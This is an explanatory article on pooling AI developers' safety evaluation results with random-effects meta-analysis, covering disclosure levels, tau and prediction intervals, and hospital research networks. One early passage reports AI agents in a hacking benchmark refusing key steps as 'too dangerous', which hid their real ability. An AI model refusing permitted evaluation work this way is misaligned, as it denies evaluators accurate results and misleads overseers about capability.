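# Pooling AI safety evaluation results across developers without sharing transcripts: what random-effects meta-analysis can and cannot do

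## What would developers share, and what would stay private?

Random-effects meta-analysis is a statistical method for combining the results of separate studies when the true value may differ between them. Medical researchers use it routinely. Each participant needs to share only an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, so hospital networks can apply the method to patient records that never leave the hospital. AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and unsafe behaviour and publish some of the results, but they keep nearly all of the underlying records private. If several developers reported their results in a suitable form, a regulator or an outside researcher could in principle estimate how common a behaviour is across their models, and how much the models differ, without reading those records.

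A site is any body that contributes one estimate to a pooled analysis, such as a developer, a government institute or a hospital.

### What a safety evaluation leaves behind

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks that someone presents to a model. A safety evaluation is one whose result bears on harm. Some safety evaluations measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. Others measure how often it misbehaves without being asked to, or how well its safeguards resist people trying to get around them.

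Every run produces a transcript, which contains the prompts, the model's outputs, the commands it sent to software tools, what the tools returned, and the score. Many evaluators use "log" to mean roughly the same thing. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) ten times on each of the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench. An agent could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, on each attempt. That makes 400 transcripts and up to a billion tokens, which most readers would see only as a single percentage.

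Performance was unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found that agents had refused to carry out key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell a refusal from a lack of skill.

### Why transcripts stay private

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends openness as the default and lists exceptions. Tests on chemical, biological or nuclear hazards may contain detailed questions and answers about making weapons. A record of a successful jailbreak, a prompt or technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, amounts to instructions for repeating it.

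Test questions also lose their value once they are public, because they end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then partly reflect memorization. Evaluators call this contamination. According to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, withholding a few questions does little good because developers can generate synthetic training data from the public ones. Only withholding a large share reduces the risk substantially.

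Developers also have reason to keep transcripts private to protect personal information and trade secrets. Transcripts of real conversations can identify the people in them, and Dubois and colleagues include filtering out personal information as a step in preparing any collection of logs. Transcripts can also expose a developer's system prompts, its tools and its model's reasoning, which competitors would like to see. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, want developers to release far more transcripts but expect resistance for these reasons. They propose anonymising the transcripts and giving independent evaluators controlled access.

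Outside testers also have material they want to keep private. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Using the model required letting Anthropic retain data from that use, and the foundation did not want to expose its private test set.

Most of these objections don't apply to a count such as "12 successes in 40 attempts", which contains no weapon recipe, test question or name. Asking developers for counts is therefore a much smaller request than asking for transcripts. They would still be somewhat reluctant, because a count can embarrass a developer or help an attacker find the model that is easiest to misuse.

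### From attempts to an estimate

Suppose a developer gives its model 40 hacking tasks, one attempt at each, and the model succeeds at 12. Its estimated success rate is 12/40, or 30%.

Another 40 tasks of the same type would probably have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary between such samples. For a proportion p from n independent attempts, the usual formula is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives √(0.30 × 0.70/40) ≈ 0.072, or about 7 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a wide 95% range, roughly 16% to 44%. With 120 successes on 400 separate tasks, the estimate would still be 30%, but the standard error would fall to 2.3 points.

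The estimand is the quantity that the estimate is meant to measure, and readers cannot identify it from the 30% figure alone. Forty attempts at one task could also yield 12 successes, with the same estimate and the same standard error by the formula, but the result would support conclusions only about that task, not about hacking tasks in general. The estimand also depends on the scoring rule. If a model has a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt at a task, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and its chance of succeeding all five times is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Evaluators report all three kinds of figure.

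Results also depend on elicitation, the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising an agent's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. So a usable estimand has to specify the model version, type of task, tools, token budget and scoring rule, because "hacking ability" alone is too vague.

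### Four levels of sharing

Developers can disclose the same evaluation in more or less detail, and each step down closes off some uses.

Full transcripts permit almost any analysis, including rescoring the answers, looking for cheating and checking whether the tasks worked. Kirgis and colleagues used transcripts to check τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents act as airline customer service staff, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Analysis of the published scores could not have revealed these problems. After they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks on which an agent succeeded five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

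Per-task counts, the number of attempts and successes on each task, are the next level of detail below transcripts. A developer can replace the tasks' names with code numbers to keep the questions secret. Counts cannot reveal a faulty task with any certainty, but if someone else finds the fault, anyone with the counts can drop the task and recalculate. Counts also show how successes are spread across tasks. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 40 tasks and succeeds 120 times in total, a rate of 30%. It may have solved 12 tasks every time and the other 28 never, or it may have solved every task about three times in ten. In the first case, repeating the attempts adds almost no information about other tasks of the type, so the standard error is still around 7 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as if they were independent would give a misleadingly small standard error of 2.3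 points.

The basic form of meta-analysis requires only one estimate and its standard error from each site. The recipient can combine the estimates and test whether they differ by more than chance would produce, but has to trust that each site calculated its standard error properly, and can no longer remove a bad task. Rare events are also a problem. If a model misbehaves in none of 40 attempts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the behaviour never occurs. A model that misbehaves 7% of the time would still show no misbehaviour in 40 attempts about once in twenty. Because safety evaluations often look for rare behaviour, even the bare totals, 0 and 40, are more useful than an estimate with a standard error.

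A pass or fail verdict, the least detailed result a developer could share, is useful for making a decision and very little else. If the bar is a 50% success rate, a model that succeeds at 2 of 40 tasks and one that succeeds at 18 both fall below it. Someone who receives ten such verdicts can count them but cannot recover an average success rate or a measure of how much the models differ.

Anything a site reports in place of its full transcripts counts as summary statistics. NAAIMES considers such figures useful for headline comparisons but insufficient on their own, and advises evaluators to keep complete logs. Keeping logs doesn't require publishing them, so a developer could follow that advice, share counts, and let an auditor inspect the logs later.

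Pooling evaluation results this way differs from federated learning, although both are described in terms of sites and private data. In federated learning, the sites train one model together. Each site computes updates on its own data and sends them to a coordinator, usually over many rounds. Pooling doesn't involve training a model. Each site finishes its own analysis and sends a few numbers, often only once, which are combined into an average and a statement of how much the sites vary.

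### What developers disclose in late 2026

Most of what outsiders know about these evaluations comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that most developers of the most advanced models document their safety evaluations in such reports. The cards are long, and one of Anthropic's has more than 200 pages, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

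A long report may not contain numbers that someone could pool. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 says in one summary passage that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra opens by stating that the model reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under the company's own framework. Tests can also change after publication. Nineteen days after release, OpenAI (2026) amended the full card for the same model to add results from updated versions of some alignment evaluations. A meta-analyst would have to decide which set of results to use.

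Reported evaluation results often omit the settings used to produce them. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a shared database of about 230,000 evaluation results, most of them on general benchmarks. Those who reported the results disclosed the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, less than a quarter of the time. The database has an optional field for prompt-by-prompt outputs, so the technical means of sharing at every level of detail already exist.

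California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risk and the results of their risk assessments, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique arguing that transparency alone is too weak. The word "results" could cover anything from per-task counts to a one-sentence reassurance. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have followed with similar legal frameworks. It lists the level of detail in developers' frameworks among the choices California makes in implementing its law.

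Chinese developers publish much less. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests privately, but a pooled analysis of published results would still mostly describe American models. This imbalance is separate from any bias caused by developers choosing which results to release.

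Developers do share transcripts with some outsiders. OpenAI has given the evaluators METR and Apollo Research access to its models' reasoning traces since GPT-5, and when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it shared records of evaluation runs with outside assessors so that they could criticise its methods. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared the terms that eight developers set for outside testers in 2025. Anthropic and xAI let testers publish after a company review that could lead to redactions, as did OpenAI for testing before release. The comparison lists no terms for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Anthropic and OpenAI have since been expanding their work with outside evaluators, though Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes open questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

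### Has anyone pooled developers' safety results?

No published random-effects analysis of developers' own safety results seems to exist as of December 2026, so the idea is still a proposal. The closest relative is probably *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026), a study of software engineering agents that treats each of 126 agent configurations as one "study" and pools their effects with a standard random-effects model. But it had access to all 64,380 step-by-step records, and it used that model because the configurations differed, not to keep the records private. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has compared developers' self-reported scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with its own runs. It checks for discrepancies one model at a time and doesn't average across developers.

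There is a reasonable case for sharing more than summaries. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can draw their own conclusions. Cotra also reports that AI companies have tried sharing evidence privately, and that this is very difficult because competitors face social and legal obstacles. Summary statistics would ease that difficulty, because developers could publish them and keep their transcripts private, but they would do much less to help outside scientists check judgement calls. There is also no settled measurement yet to summarise for the risk that most concerns Cotra, people losing control of AI systems. Pooling has better prospects where success and failure already have agreed meanings, as in a hacking exercise that an agent either completes or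 does not.

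## How does a random-effects meta-analysis combine separate estimates?

Each site sends an estimate and a standard error, and the random-effects model averages the estimates with weights that fall between equal weights and weights based purely on precision. Equal weights would treat a site that ran 40 attempts the same as one that ran 4,000. Weighting purely by precision could let one very large site decide the result, even if its model were unlike the others. The data determine how close the weights are to each extreme.

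### Two levels of variation

Call the estimate from site i yᵢ and its standard error sᵢ. Behind the estimate is the site's true value θᵢ, the result it would get from an unlimited number of attempts. The model has two lines:

yᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, sᵢ²)

θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²)

N(a, b) stands for a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean a and variance b, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. In the top line, each estimate differs from its own site's true value by a sampling error with variance sᵢ². In the bottom line, the true values themselves vary around a mean μ with standard deviation τ (tau), which is called the heterogeneity. Both sources of variation contribute to an estimate's total variance around μ, which is sᵢ² + τ².

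The common-effect model, also called the fixed-effect model, is the special case where tau is zero, so every site has the same true value and the estimates differ only by chance. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, accept this assumption for flawless studies of the same physical constant but find it untenable for most medical and social research. The assumption is at least as hard to believe for models from different AI developers, which would all have to misbehave at exactly the same rate.

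A random-effects model treats developers as random draws, even though nobody sampled them at random. Higgins and colleagues argue that the model needs exchangeability rather than random sampling. Exchangeability means that, before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect one developer's true value to be higher than another's. The assumption fails if, for example, one developer gave its agent ten times the token budget. The analyst can then add token budget to the model as an explanatory variable and assume exchangeability only for the differences that remain.

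### Where the weights come from

The pooled mean is a weighted average of the estimates, in which site i's estimate gets a share aᵢ and the shares add up to 1. Every estimate is centred on μ, so the pooled mean equals μ on average for any choice of shares. The sensible choice is the one that makes the pooled mean vary least from one set of data to another.

The variance of the average is Σaᵢ²(sᵢ² + τ²), where Σ means the sum over all sites. At the minimum, moving a sliver of weight from one site to another can't reduce this sum any further, which happens only if aᵢ(sᵢ² + τ²) is the same for every site. Each share must therefore be proportional to

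wᵢ = 1/(sᵢ² + τ²).

The pooled mean is Σwᵢyᵢ/Σwᵢ, and its standard error is 1/√Σwᵢ. The common-effect model uses the same formulas with weights of 1/sᵢ².

If two sites have standard errors of 0.1 and 0.3, their weights under the common-effect model are 100 and 11, so the more precise site counts nine times as much. If tau is 0.5, the weights become 1/0.26 and 1/0.34, or 3.8 and 2.9, which are nearly equal. When the true values differ a lot, even a perfect measurement at one site tells us only that site's value, which is a single draw from a wide distribution.

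This also limits how much large samples can improve precision. With k sites, the standard error of the pooled mean can't fall below τ/√k, however many attempts each site runs, so beyond some point a more precise average requires more sites.

### Five invented trials

In this example, which uses invented numbers, five trials each test whether an AI assistant helps people complete a task. Each reports a risk ratio, the share of people who succeeded with the assistant divided by the share who succeeded without it. In medicine, "risk" means the probability of any outcome, including a good one. Analysts pool the natural logarithms of the risk ratios because on that scale doubling and halving are equally far from no effect, at +0.69 and −0.69.

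| Trial | Log risk ratio | Standard error | Risk ratio | Weight, common-effect | Weight, random-effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.11 | 21% | 21% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.65 | 13% | 16% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.22 | 37% | 29% |
| D | 0.90 | 0.30 | 2.46 | 9% | 12% |
| E | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.49 | 21% | 21% |

The calculation starts with the common-effect model, whose weights, 1/sᵢ², are 25, 16, 44.4, 11.1 and 25. The weights add up to 121.6, and the weighted mean is 0.324.

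The next step is to measure how much the trials disagree, using a statistic that William Cochran proposed in 1954 and that is now called Q. Q is the sum of the trials' squared distances from the weighted mean, with each distance divided by the trial's standard error before squaring. The five trials contribute 1.25, 0.50, 0.68, 3.69 and 0.14, so Q = 6.26, and more than half of that comes from trial D.

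If all five trials had the same true value, Q would average k − 1 = 4. A Q of 6.26 or more would then occur by chance about 18% of the time, so these data don't rule out a common effect. They don't support one either, because the test based on Q has little power when there are few trials and could easily miss a real difference between sites.

I-squared expresses the excess as a share of the total:

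I² = (Q − (k − 1))/Q = 2.26/6.26 = 36%.

Roughly 36% of the variation between the five estimates is attributed to heterogeneity, and the rest to sampling error.

Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird (1986) estimated tau from the excess of Q over k − 1. Heterogeneity raises the expected value of Q from k − 1 to k − 1 + Cτ², where C = Σw − Σw²/Σw is calculated from the common-effect weights. In the example, C is 121.6 − 29.7 = 91.9. Setting the expected value equal to the observed Q gives τ² = 2.26/91.9 = 0.0246, so tau = 0.157. If Q is below k − 1, the formula gives a negative variance and the analyst sets tau to zero.

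A tau of 0.157 on the log scale means that a site one standard deviation above the average has a risk ratio about 17% higher than the average site's.

Adding 0.0246 to each squared standard error gives the random-effects weights in the last column. Trial C loses influence and Trial D gains some. The pooled mean rises from 0.324 to 0.353, a risk ratio of 1.42. On average across sites, people with the assistant succeeded about 42% more often.

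### Three intervals around the same mean

The standard error of the pooled mean is 0.118. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the pooled mean and converting back from logarithms gives the usual 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio, 1.13 to 1.79. This interval is for the average across sites and is calculated as if tau were known to be exactly 0.157.

Five trials are too few to estimate tau that precisely. Joachim Hartung and Guido Knapp, and independently Kurex Sidik and Jeffrey Jonkman, proposed a correction that multiplies the squared standard error by a factor q, which measures how widely the estimates scatter compared with what the fitted model implies. In the example q is 1.09, so the standard error rises only a little, to 0.123. The correction also replaces 1.96 with 2.78, taken from a t-distribution with k − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom. A t-distribution is a bell curve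 with thicker tails, which allow for the uncertainty in a spread estimated from only a few numbers. The Hartung-Knapp interval is 1.01 to 2.00. It is still a range for the average, but it better reflects the uncertainty in the estimates, and it only just excludes "no effect".

Someone deciding whether to use the assistant at a sixth site needs a different range, because that site won't have the average effect. The prediction interval is the range in which the true value at a new site is expected to fall. Higgins and colleagues proposed a simple formula for it:

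μ̂ ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where μ̂ is the pooled mean, SE its standard error, and t comes from a t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. With 3 degrees of freedom t is 3.18, and the interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.76 to 2.66. At a new site the assistant might well more than double people's success, or it might make them somewhat worse. The same formula puts the chance that it does harm at about 8%.

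Even when the average effect is probably positive, the effect at the next site could still be negative, and a reader who sees only the confidence interval will miss this. Higgins and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, which had no detectable heterogeneity, with 80 artificial studies whose results varied widely. A random-effects analysis gave exactly the same mean and confidence interval for both sets, because the larger number of artificial studies made up for their disagreement.

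This can change the conclusions of a real meta-analysis. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) reanalysed seven trials of the antidepressant vortioxetine. On a 60-point depression scale, the drug reduced scores by an average of 3.57 points more than a placebo, with a confidence interval of 2.17 to 4.97. Doctors generally consider a two-point reduction meaningful. Their widest prediction interval ran from a benefit of 8.1 points to a harm of 0.94.

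A prediction interval is a range for the new site's true value. The estimate that site reports would vary more, because it would also contain sampling error. The interval is valid only if the new site is exchangeable with the old ones, so a range calculated from five American developers may be of little use for a Chinese developer that tests and trains its models differently.

#### How far to trust the corrected intervals

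IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, found that the Hartung-Knapp correction considerably outperformed the standard approach, which often produces the wrong rate of false positives. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, a tutorial from July 2026, recommends the correction as the primary method and warns that the standard intervals are deceptively narrow with fewer than about ten studies.

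When a few estimates happen to agree closely, q falls below 1 and the correction shrinks the standard error, sometimes so much that the interval is narrower than a common-effect analysis would give. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, examined a modified version that avoids this by keeping q at 1 or above. In the invented example q is already above 1, so both versions give the same answer. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung-Knapp modification for random-effects meta-analysis*, judged the correction a suitable replacement for the standard method, but advised analysts to also report conventional results as a check.

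Prediction intervals are less reliable. Higgins and colleagues called their choice of k − 2 degrees of freedom a compromise, and Mátrai and colleagues point out that it has no convincing theoretical basis. The choice matters a great deal with five sites. Replacing the multiplier of 3.18 with 1.96, the normal-distribution value that some software uses by default, would shrink the example's interval from 0.76–2.66 to 0.97–2.09.

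Mátrai and colleagues also ran simulations with known true values, covering 3,024 combinations of study number, study size, heterogeneity and distribution. A more elaborate method, the parametric bootstrap, averaged close to the intended 95% coverage, even with three to five studies. But coverage varied widely between intervals. With five studies and high heterogeneity, about 60% of the intervals covered more than 99% of the true values, while a minority covered only 20% to 60%. So a published 95% prediction interval from a few sites is probably too wide, but occasionally it is far too narrow.

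### I-squared does not measure how much sites differ

I-squared is the most widely reported number about heterogeneity, and people often read it as the amount by which true values vary. Julian Higgins and Simon Thompson introduced it in 2002 as something else, a measure of how inconsistent the results look given their precision. It is approximately

I² = τ²/(τ² + s²),

where s² is a typical squared standard error. If the trials get larger, s² shrinks and I-squared rises, although the sites are no more different than before.

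In the invented example, tau is 0.157 and I-squared is 36%. If tau stayed the same but every trial had four times as many participants, the standard errors would halve and I-squared would be about 69%. With a hundred times as many, it would be about 98%. In *An absolute measure of heterogeneity for lnOR in meta-analysis*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose a replacement for I-squared that doesn't depend on sample size, for outcomes measured as log odds ratios.

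The same pattern appears in real data. Jackson and White (2018), in *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*, pooled 40 studies with 170,201 participants on the link between smoking and a blood marker of inflammation. Tau was about 0.14 on a log scale, slightly less than in the invented example, but I-squared was 93%.

In *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, Higgins and López-López (2025) regret that the labels "low", "moderate" and "high" for I-squared values of 25%, 50% and 75% have spread far beyond the randomised trials they were meant for. The labels are especially unhelpful for simple proportions, as the median I-squared was 96.9% across 134 meta-analyses of how common a condition is. An AI model's success rate is also a simple proportion, and a developer can easily run thousands of attempts, so pooled evaluation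 results would often have an I-squared above 90% even if the differences between models were too small to matter.

I-squared also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. In *What are we modeling?*, Pustejovsky (2025) analysed the same set of nicotine replacement therapy trials using several effect measures. I-squared was 37% for risk ratios and 64% for risk differences.

Higgins and López-López recommend reporting tau itself to describe how much the sites differ, preferably with a prediction interval. A reader can compare a tau of 5 percentage points directly with the difference that would matter for a decision.

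### Estimating tau from a handful of sites

Tau is a standard deviation, here estimated from only five sites, and each site's result includes sampling error. The Q-profile method gives a confidence interval for tau by finding every value that would make the observed disagreement between sites unsurprising. For the invented trials, the estimate is 0.157 and the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 0.86. The results are therefore compatible with the assistant working equally well everywhere (tau of 0), but also with a site one standard deviation above the average having more than twice the average risk ratio (tau of 0.86).

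An estimate of zero for tau can also be very uncertain. Jackson and White pooled 12 small trials of a treatment to help people stop smoking, with 536 participants in total. Three methods all gave an estimate of exactly zero, but the confidence interval went up to 0.95. In the 40 large studies of the blood marker, the interval was only about 0.11 to 0.19.

DerSimonian and Laird's method became the default in much software because it needs no iteration. Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Methods to estimate the between-study variance and its uncertainty in meta-analysis*, reviewed 16 estimators and found that this method's estimates can be too high or too low. Setting negative values to zero raises the estimate on average, particularly when studies are few or imprecise. In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, the estimate has been too low when tau is large.

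Two alternatives are in common use:

- The Paule-Mandel method recalculates Q with weights that include tau, 1/(sᵢ² + τ²), and adjusts tau until Q equals k − 1. In the example, tau = 0.157 gives a recalculated Q of 4.38, which is still above 4, so tau has to rise to 0.181.
- Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) looks for the tau under which the observed estimates would have been most probable, with a correction for having estimated the mean from the same data. Without the correction, the answer tends to be too small. In the example REML gives 0.129.

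| Method | Tau | Pooled risk ratio | Usual 95% interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REML | 0.129 | 1.41 | 1.14 to 1.75 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| DerSimonian-Laird | 0.157 | 1.42 | 1.13 to 1.79 | 0.76 to 2.66 |
| Paule-Mandel | 0.181 | 1.43 | 1.12 to 1.83 | 0.71 to 2.88 |

The methods differ here mainly in how heavily they count Trial D, which has the most extreme result and the largest standard error. Paule-Mandel counts a given deviation in Trial D 0.45 times as much as the same deviation in Trial C, the most precise trial. DerSimonian-Laird counts it 0.25 times as much, and REML 0.13 times.

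Veroniki and colleagues favour Paule-Mandel in general and REML for continuous outcomes such as test scores, but they note that the evidence comes from simulations with different set-ups. In this example, the choice of estimator barely changes the mean. It changes the prediction interval more, but this change is still small compared with the uncertainty about tau. A better estimator can't make up for having only five sites, and a pooled analysis of leading AI developers would probably have fewer than ten. Analysts can add outside information about plausible values of tau through a prior distribution, if they are willing to defend it.

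### When the bell curve is wrong

The model assumes that each site's estimate is normally distributed around that site's true value, and that the true values are normally distributed across sites. The central limit theorem supports only the first assumption, because an average over many independent attempts is approximately normal. The approximation is poor when attempts are few or events are rare. A site with no events has a misleading estimated standard error of zero, which would give it infinite weight in a common-effect analysis.

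Proportions have a related problem, because the standard error depends on the estimate. With 40 attempts each, a site with 2 successes gets about five times the common-effect weight of a site with 20, because its rate is closer to zero. This makes the pooled rate too low. Jackson and White describe the same kind of dependence for other measures, and note that it causes less bias as tau grows and the weights become more equal.

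No theorem guarantees that the true values at different sites follow a normal distribution. Suppose half of all developers' models misbehave in 5% of tests and the other half in 55%, because only some developers trained against the misbehaviour. The mean is 30%, a rate that no model has, and a normal prediction interval would be centred on it.

Higgins and colleagues show that the pooled mean and the DerSimonian-Laird estimate of tau don't require the true effects to be normally distributed across sites, and that the usual confidence interval is approximately valid without normality if there are many studies. The prediction interval relies heavily on normality. If the mean and tau were known exactly and the effects were normally distributed, 95% of them would lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, which in the invented example means risk ratios of 1.05 to 1.94. Without any assumption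 about the distribution's shape, at least 95% are only guaranteed to lie within 4.47 standard deviations, or 0.71 to 2.87.

Noma, Nagashima and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-analysis Using Flexible Random-effects Distribution Models*, found two published meta-analyses in which the assumed shape of the distribution of true effects changed the results. One pooled 25 trials of weight-loss programmes for people with fatty liver disease, and a few of those trials had much larger effects than the rest. Under the normal model, the prediction interval ran from a loss of 10.7 kg to a gain of 3.7 kg. A skewed distribution fitted better and gave an interval from a loss of 13.0 kg to a gain of 0.2 kg. The estimated chance that the programme would work in a new trial rose from 84% to 97%.

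Models that relax the normality assumption need more data than a small group of sites can offer. *Meta-analysis models relaxing the random-effects normality assumption* (Panagiotopoulou, Evrenoglou and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models on simulated data, including skewed and two-peaked distributions. The ordinary normal model with REML did about as well as the more complicated ones in most scenarios. The most flexible models were better at recovering distinct clusters of studies, but they failed to produce stable estimates in extra simulations with five studies and moderate heterogeneity. When heterogeneity was large, every model estimated the mean poorly.

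They recommend starting with the normal model and trying others if the data look clearly non-normal. Data from five sites will rarely show clearly whether the normal model fits, so an analyst who suspects that the developers fall into two groups would do better to find out what separates the groups, such as how they trained or tested their models, and ask each site to report it.

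## How do hospitals pool results without moving patient records?

Hospitals that study a drug together usually can't combine their patients' records in one place because privacy laws and local rules prevent it. Instead, each hospital runs the same program on its own database and sends summary statistics to a coordinating team, which combines them. Researchers call such a group a distributed research network. One of the largest is OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics), an international collaboration whose members share methods and software but not patient records.

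### One program, many databases

Burkard, Camprubi and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices to Design, Plan, and Execute Large-Scale Federated Analyses*, describe a study of drug shortages that a European network within OHDSI ran on 52 databases in 19 countries, covering more than 617 million people. The work went in this order:

1. Each site converted its records to a common format, the OMOP Common Data Model, which fixes the layout of the tables and the codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. Owners of about 550 databases worldwide had done this by 2024.
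2. The study leads wrote a protocol and one analysis program. A colleague who had not written the program ran it first, then about five sites tried it, and only then did everyone receive it, with the versions of all supporting software locked.
3. Each site ran the program on its own computers. This took between a few hours and several days, or weeks if something went wrong.
4. The sites checked their output and returned only aggregate results, such as the number of people using a drug each year.

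*HEalth Data Research OMOP Network (HERON‐UK)* (Campanile, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar arrangement among seven British data providers. Before joining, a provider has to run a set of benchmark tasks without errors, which shows that its tables are filled in and correctly formatted. Each provider also applies its own release rules and blanks out any count below a minimum it sets.

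The shared program removes a lot of avoidable variation before pooling. *Combining Cox Regressions Across a Heterogeneous Distributed Research Network* (Schuemie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of antidepressants that counted a patient as having acute liver injury only if an emergency room or hospital ward had recorded the diagnosis. New users of a drug needed a year of earlier records, and a treatment could have gaps of up to 30 days. If each hospital had made these choices separately, their results would have differed even with identical patients. A random-effects model would have counted those differences as heterogeneity, and nobody could have separated them from real differences afterwards.

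Real differences between hospitals remain. In the British network, the median patient is 6 years old at a children's hospital and 50 at the Leeds hospitals. No program can remove this difference, and tau should reflect it.

Getting many sites to run one program is slow. Burkard and colleagues' project took about 18 months. They invited about 200 database owners, of whom 92 expressed interest, 67 sent the results of a feasibility check, 63 passed it and 54 returned at least one set of results. The study leads then had to exclude two that did not send proof of ethical approval in time. The program also couldn't handle the database software at two sites.

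For AI developers, the equivalent would be one evaluation program with fixed tasks, tools, token budget and scoring, which each developer runs on its own models. This would probably be easier for developers in one respect, because they could generate new results in the right format instead of converting years of old records, as hospitals have to.

### Why few events mislead an ordinary meta-analysis

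Drug safety studies often look for events so rare that even very large databases contain only a few. Schuemie and colleagues cite a comparison of two epilepsy drugs in 10 databases covering more than 300 million patients. About 350,000 people had taken one of the drugs, and 125 of them developed angioedema (swelling beneath the skin). Several sites had no cases.

Such studies usually measure the hazard ratio, the rate at which events occur in people taking one drug divided by the rate in people taking the other. Each site estimates it with a Cox model, a standard regression for the time until an event. The model gives every possible hazard ratio a likelihood, which measures how well that ratio fits the site's data. The likelihood forms a curve when plotted against the hazard ratio on a log scale, and the curve peaks at the site's estimate. A wider curve means the estimate is less certain.

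An ordinary meta-analysis keeps only the position of the curve's peak and a standard error, and assumes the curve is normal, and therefore symmetrical. This does little harm when there are hundreds of events, but when there are only a handful, the true curve is lopsided and a normal curve fits it poorly.

*EvidenceSynthesis*, a presentation by Schuemie and Chen of software for this problem, shows a real site where 3 of 22,002 people on one drug had the outcome, compared with 25 of 130,200 on the other. The estimated hazard ratio was 1.02, with a 95% interval of 0.27 to 3.78 from the normal approximation and 0.22 to 3.31 from the actual curve. The approximation therefore understated the evidence against a high ratio and overstated the evidence against a low one.

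Chance also distorts the weights. The squared standard error of a log ratio is roughly 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the numbers of events in the two groups. Suppose two sites each have 25 events in the larger group, but by luck one has a single event in the smaller group and the other has five. Under a common-effect model their weights are about 0.96 and 4.2, so the site with the higher ratio counts more than four times as much. When the same group is the smaller one everywhere, this error tends to point the same way at every site, so adding sites narrows the interval around the wrong value without cancelling the error.

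The problem is worse for a site with no events in one group. Another of Schuemie and Chen's real sites had 0 events among 2,834 people on one drug and 10 among 15,168 on the other. The fit to these data keeps improving as the hazard ratio falls toward zero, so the curve has no peak and the site has no estimate to send. Analysts typically drop such sites.

Yet the site's data are informative. If the drugs were equally risky and the groups had equal follow-up, all 10 events would fall in the larger group about 18% of the time. If the hazard ratio were 3, that would happen only about 1% of the time. A rough calculation from the counts rules out ratios above about 1.9 at the one-sided 95% level. Dropping such sites discards evidence that the ratio is low and keeps the sites where chance produced an event.

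### Sending the curve instead of the estimate

Schuemie and colleagues' remedy is for each site to share an approximation to its whole likelihood curve. The most direct way is a grid. The site calculates the logarithm of the likelihood at 1,000 hazard ratios between 0.1 and 10 and sends the 1,000 values. A more compact way is to fit a flexible formula to the log-likelihood,

−(β − μ)²/(2σ²) × e^(γ(β − μ)),

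and send only μ, σ and γ. Here β is the log hazard ratio. If γ is zero, the formula describes a normal curve. If γ is positive, the curve drops more steeply on the right of μ than on the left, as it does when the group of interest has few events. Both ways still work when a group has no events, because neither needs a peak.

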